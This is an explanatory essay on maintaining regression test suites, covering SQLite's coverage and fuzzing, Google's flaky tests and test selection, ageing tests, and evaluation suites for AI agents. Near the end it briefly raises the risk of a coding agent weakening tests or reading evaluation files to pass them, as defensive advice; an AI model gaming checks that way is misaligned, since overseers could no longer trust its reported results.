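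## Keeping a growing suite useful: SQLite and Google

If a team adds a check for every defect, its test suite keeps growing. Every check takes machine time, and one that fails for no good reason also takes a person's time. The developers of SQLite, a database engine embedded in other programs, run every test before each release. Google has too many tests to run them all on every change, so its engineers have to choose which ones to run.

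### SQLite's tests for reported bugs

SQLite's developers don't consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would expose it. This rule has produced thousands of tests, according to the SQLite website. In May 2023 the library had about 156,000 lines of code, and the project had 92 million lines of test code and scripts, 590 times as much.

Many of these tests don't come from bug reports. One suite sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and four other database engines and compares the answers, so the developers don't have to rely on SQLite for the expected results. Another group simulates a memory shortage. The program's first request for memory fails in the first run, its second fails in the next run, and so on until the operation finishes without a failed request.

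Before adding a change, SQLite's developers usually run a quick subset of about 300,000 test cases, which takes a few minutes instead of a few hours. Before a release, every suite must pass on several platforms. The developers also work through a checklist of about 200 items by hand and record who completed each step and when. They have sometimes noticed a problem while running an item even though its test passed.

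### What full coverage missed

SQLite's tests also meet a strict standard of coverage. The usual measure, statement coverage, is the share of lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* requires the tests to take every decision in the code both ways. Consider this line of C, which adds 1 to `d` if two conditions hold:

`if( a>b && c!=25 ){ d++; }`

One test is enough to cover the statement. Branch coverage needs three: one where `a` is not greater than `b`, one where `a` is greater but `c` equals 25, and one where both conditions hold. SQLite's core has 100% coverage by branch and by a related standard, MC/DC, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

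All three tests can pass even if the line has a bug. If `d` already holds the largest number it can store, adding 1 will overflow, and none of the tests has to try that value. Coverage also can't reveal a missing safeguard, because unwritten code has no branches to test.

*Fuzzing* finds many such faults by feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs. In 2014 the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop introduced a practical way to detect when an input makes the program do something new, and to keep altering that input. SQLite had long aimed for full test coverage, yet for a while fuzzers found many problems in it, including crashes and a few wrong answers. The researcher Manuel Rigger later built fuzzers that look for wrong answers and found many more, mostly in obscure conversions between data types.

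The coverage target may have made some of these faults more likely. Cautious programmers add checks for situations that should never occur, but no test can trigger these checks, so they lower the coverage score. Deleting the checks raises the score but leaves the program less protected against malicious input, much as Goodhart's law would predict. SQLite's developers keep the checks and mark them so that the coverage measurement skips them. They now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing.

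SQLite's developers keep a few thousand of the billions of inputs their fuzzers try and rerun them in the permanent suite. These are inputs that caused new behaviour, including every one that exposed a bug. The developers also concede that full coverage is probably not worth the effort for a typical application.

### Google's cost of running everything

In 2016 Google's developers submitted about one change per second, and the company's main testing system ran 150 million tests a day. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) explains why Google could no longer test each change separately. The computing power needed depends on the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests, so it quadruples when both double, and both were growing.

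Google therefore bundles many changes together and runs the affected tests once on the result. This saves a lot of work, but when a test fails, somebody has to find out which change broke it. In one month of 2016, Memon and colleagues looked at 5.56 million of Google's test targets, each a single test or a group that runs together. Of these, 91.3% passed and never failed, and only 1.23% detected a developer breaking or fixing something.

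Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) report in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* that demand for testing would still grow by a double-digit percentage each year if Google did nothing to limit it.

### Flaky tests

A *flaky* test both passes and fails on the same code, for example because it depends on which of two events happens first. Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that 1.5% of the company's test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Real breakages are rare, so even a low rate of flaky results can account for most new failures.

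At that rate, a project with 1,000 tests could expect about 15 false failures each time it ran them all. Developers learned to dismiss failures in flaky tests, including some that were real. In 2017 Google found that about 63,000 of its tests, under 2% of the total, had a flaky run in a single week, and that larger tests were more likely to be flaky. These figures are old, but Google doesn't appear to have published newer ones for the same measures.

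One remedy for flaky tests is to rerun them. Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. If a test fails by chance in 10% of runs, this cuts its false alarms to one in a thousand. But if a real bug makes the test fail in half of its runs, the bug will go unreported seven times out of eight.

Another remedy is *quarantine*. A tool at Google removed very flaky tests from the set that could block a change and filed a bug report asking developers to repair them. Micco warned that this could easily hide a real fault, since a program with a timing bug also fails only some of the time. In reply to a reader, he said Google kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests were masking real bugs.

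Repairing a flaky test can be slow because a developer first has to see it fail. *FlakyGuard* (2025) tested an automatic repair tool on Uber's code. Researchers ran each test 1,000 times to capture one failure, though even that many runs can miss a rare one.

### Choosing which tests to run

Google's build system records which code each test depends on, so after a change it can skip every test that the change cannot affect. That still leaves too many tests to run often, so Kondareddy and colleagues trained a model to rank the affected tests by how likely they are to have just broken. The model uses information that takes little computation to collect, such as how often a test has failed recently and how closely it depends on the changed files. The system runs the top-ranked tests about every 20 minutes.

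Running a quarter of the targets this way found 85% of the changes that broke something. A random quarter found 56%. This is more than 25% because a bad change often breaks several tests, and running any one of them is enough to detect it. If a change breaks three tests, a random quarter has a 58% chance of including at least one. With the model's choices, the median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37. The unselected tests still run in a slower full cycle, so a wrong prediction delays the discovery of a fault but doesn't prevent it.

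Google has also moved some tests closer to release. Its software increasingly has to run on two kinds of processor, x86 and Arm, and testing everything on both would double the work. *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that normally runs each test on only one kind and runs it on the other before a release. This saves about 25% of the machine cost, but about four more breakages a day take over 12 hours to detect. Kondareddy and colleagues counted about 20,000 breaking changes in three months, or about 220 a day, so the delay affects roughly 2% of breakages if the two papers count them in similar ways.

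### Which failures block a release, and who handles them

SQLite and Google are both stricter about releases than about individual changes. At Google, the tests run before a change goes in are a "best-effort" attempt to stop most breakages, but a release requires every test project it depends on to pass. Most teams can copy this by running fast, reliable checks on every change and the slow ones before a release.

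Someone also has to be responsible for fixing each failure. Google's system emails the developers and searches for the change that caused the failure. It can reverse that change automatically, but only if the change broke at least ten targets, because flaky tests can make the search identify the wrong change. Most breaking changes affect fewer than ten targets, so people have to deal with those. Henderson and colleagues analysed release failures and found about 130 projects that had failed every time, all of which had been abandoned.

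### How often old tests catch anything

In *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?*, Feldt (2013) followed 1,620 tests of a large system at the telecoms company Ericsson through more than half a million runs. The tests came in two groups from different branches of the software.

| Age of the test | Runs that failed, main group | Runs that failed, second group |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 11.0% | 4.1% |
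| Second year | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Third year | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Fourth year | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Old tests fail much less often, but they still fail. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a test that runs every night would fail about once in its fourth year. Ericsson's developers stopped using only 6.4% of the tests in the main group and 1.0% of those in the second.

Feldt counted failures, though, and a failure doesn't always mean a test has found a bug. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, examined 935 failed test runs from 61 open-source Java projects. About 13% were flaky. Of the rest, the researchers attributed 74% to faults in the program and 26% to broken or outdated tests, based mainly on whether developers had fixed the failure by changing the program or the tests. This method would count a good test as broken or outdated if a developer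 weakened it to get a change through. The study also covered only failures that developers resolved by the next run, so harder cases may look different.

Neither study separates tests written for past bugs from other tests, so neither shows how often old bugs return. SQLite's website doesn't give a count either. The best evidence that fixed faults come back is still Project Zero's review of security holes, many of which were variants of holes that developers had already patched.

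A low failure rate is a good reason to run a test less often but a weak reason to delete it, since even one failure may reveal a defect that would have lost a customer's data. Old tests also let developers change old code without fear of breaking it, and SQLite's developers say their recent features and speed improvements would have been impossible without such tests. Teams can save a lot just by choosing when to run tests. Labuschagne and colleagues describe a Microsoft tool that skips a test when running it would probably cost more than skipping it. In a trial on past data, it skipped 35% to 50% of tests and let 0.2% to 13% of defects through.

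The case for pruning is much stronger for noisy tests. A test that often fails for no apparent reason wastes time and leads people to ignore other tests. If nobody will repair it, the team loses little by removing it, as long as someone has first checked whether the failures come from a real fault in the program.

### Obsolete or merely inconvenient

A developer whose change makes an old test fail has a motive to call the test obsolete. The purpose of the change helps show whether it is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) gives the example of a test that expects a database query to return an empty location. The change that breaks it has a six-word title, which is enough to show that the developer meant to alter that result. If a change meant to speed up the search page broke the same test, the developer would have to explain why the location had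 changed.

Some tests fail because they expect the wrong behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) calls a test "fault-enforcing" if it passes on faulty code and fails once somebody fixes the fault. One example is Django's old test that required its integer validator to accept −42.5. Other outdated tests keep passing, so they are easier to overlook. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) calls a test "stale" if it still passes after a change but no longer reflects what the program is meant to do.

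| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The test fails, and operators still want the old behaviour | Repair the program |
| The test fails because the team decided to change the behaviour | Rewrite the expected result, and record the decision |
| The test fails over a detail that no operator needs | Rewrite it to check the behaviour |
| The test passes but describes an outdated rule | Rewrite it |
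| The team has removed the feature | Retire the test |
| Two tests seem to check the same thing | Merge them if the remaining test catches the same planted changes |

The last row needs care, because two tests can run the same code and check different results. Labuschagne and colleagues describe an experiment by Koochakzadeh and Garousi on a suite of 82 tests. A tool that looked only at coverage marked 52 as redundant, but removing those reduced the suite's score on planted changes by 31%. A person who reviewed the tool's suggestions removed 11 tests without lowering the score.

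These decisions are still hard to automate. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) reports that the tool ReAccept identified and updated obsolete tests with about 60% accuracy. A sensible precaution is to have someone who didn't write the change approve any edit that weakens a test, especially when a coding agent wrote it.

### Evaluations that an agent nearly always passes

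Evaluations of AI agents also become outdated as the agents improve. When an agent nearly always passes a task, the team can keep that task as a regression check, as Anthropic recommends, but it then needs harder tasks to measure progress. Qodo, which makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single, short requests and the model's gains were on longer work.

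A perfect score is too strict a requirement for a whole suite of such tasks. If the agent passes each of 50 tasks 98% of the time, a team that runs each task once and requires them all to pass will block a harmless change 64% of the time, and would soon have the same problem with flaky tests as Google.

Anthropic's guide for teams that use Claude Code advises writing an evaluation for every production incident and keeping it in the suite as a regression test. The team that owned the incident should write it, because that team knows best what went wrong and has a reason to care whether the evaluation works. Anthropic found a dedicated team most effective for the shared software that runs the evaluations.

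The guide illustrates the value of an old evaluation with an imaginary insurance company. The agent's standing instructions include a line against logging whole responses, since they may contain personal data. Someone deletes the line to shorten the file, thinking that another check covers it. That check looks only for fields labelled as personal, but an unlabelled field contains a customer's name and phone number. The agent logs the whole response, the evaluation fails, and the line is restored before the change takes effect. The evaluation might have passed every night for the previous year, and a team that removed evaluations that rarely failed would have deleted it.

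### Keeping some cases out of tuning

A regression suite becomes a less reliable measure of an agent once a team uses it to improve that agent. If the team keeps the best of many versions, part of the winning score is luck, which rerunning the tasks would expose. But the team may also have read the failures and added instructions that help only with those tasks. In that case, the score would stay high however often the team reran them.

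Only tasks not used in tuning can reveal this. In Anthropic's guide, the evaluation files are deleted from the agent's working copy so that the agent can't read them, but the people who write the agent's instructions still can. A team therefore also has to exclude some cases from its own tuning and keep them out of public code that future models may train on.

Google's work on test selection suggests how to choose those cases. Kondareddy and colleagues trained their model on earlier weeks and tested it on later ones, because mixing the weeks at random would have leaked information about the state of the code and made the model look better than it was. Maintainers of an evaluation suite can do the same by holding back the most recent incidents, which also resemble the agent's current work more closely than older ones.

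This conflicts slightly with the advice to turn each incident into a regression test. Once a team has adjusted the agent to handle an incident, the evaluation for it shows whether that repair still works, but not whether the agent can handle similar cases. The team can write two evaluations instead. In the insurance example, one would repeat the request that exposed the phone number, and the team could use it while repairing the agent. The other might test a request for logging in a different part of the program, and the team would not use it until the repair was finished. If the agent fails the second evaluation and the team uses that failure to improve the instructions, the second becomes a regression test too, and the team needs a new case to hold back.
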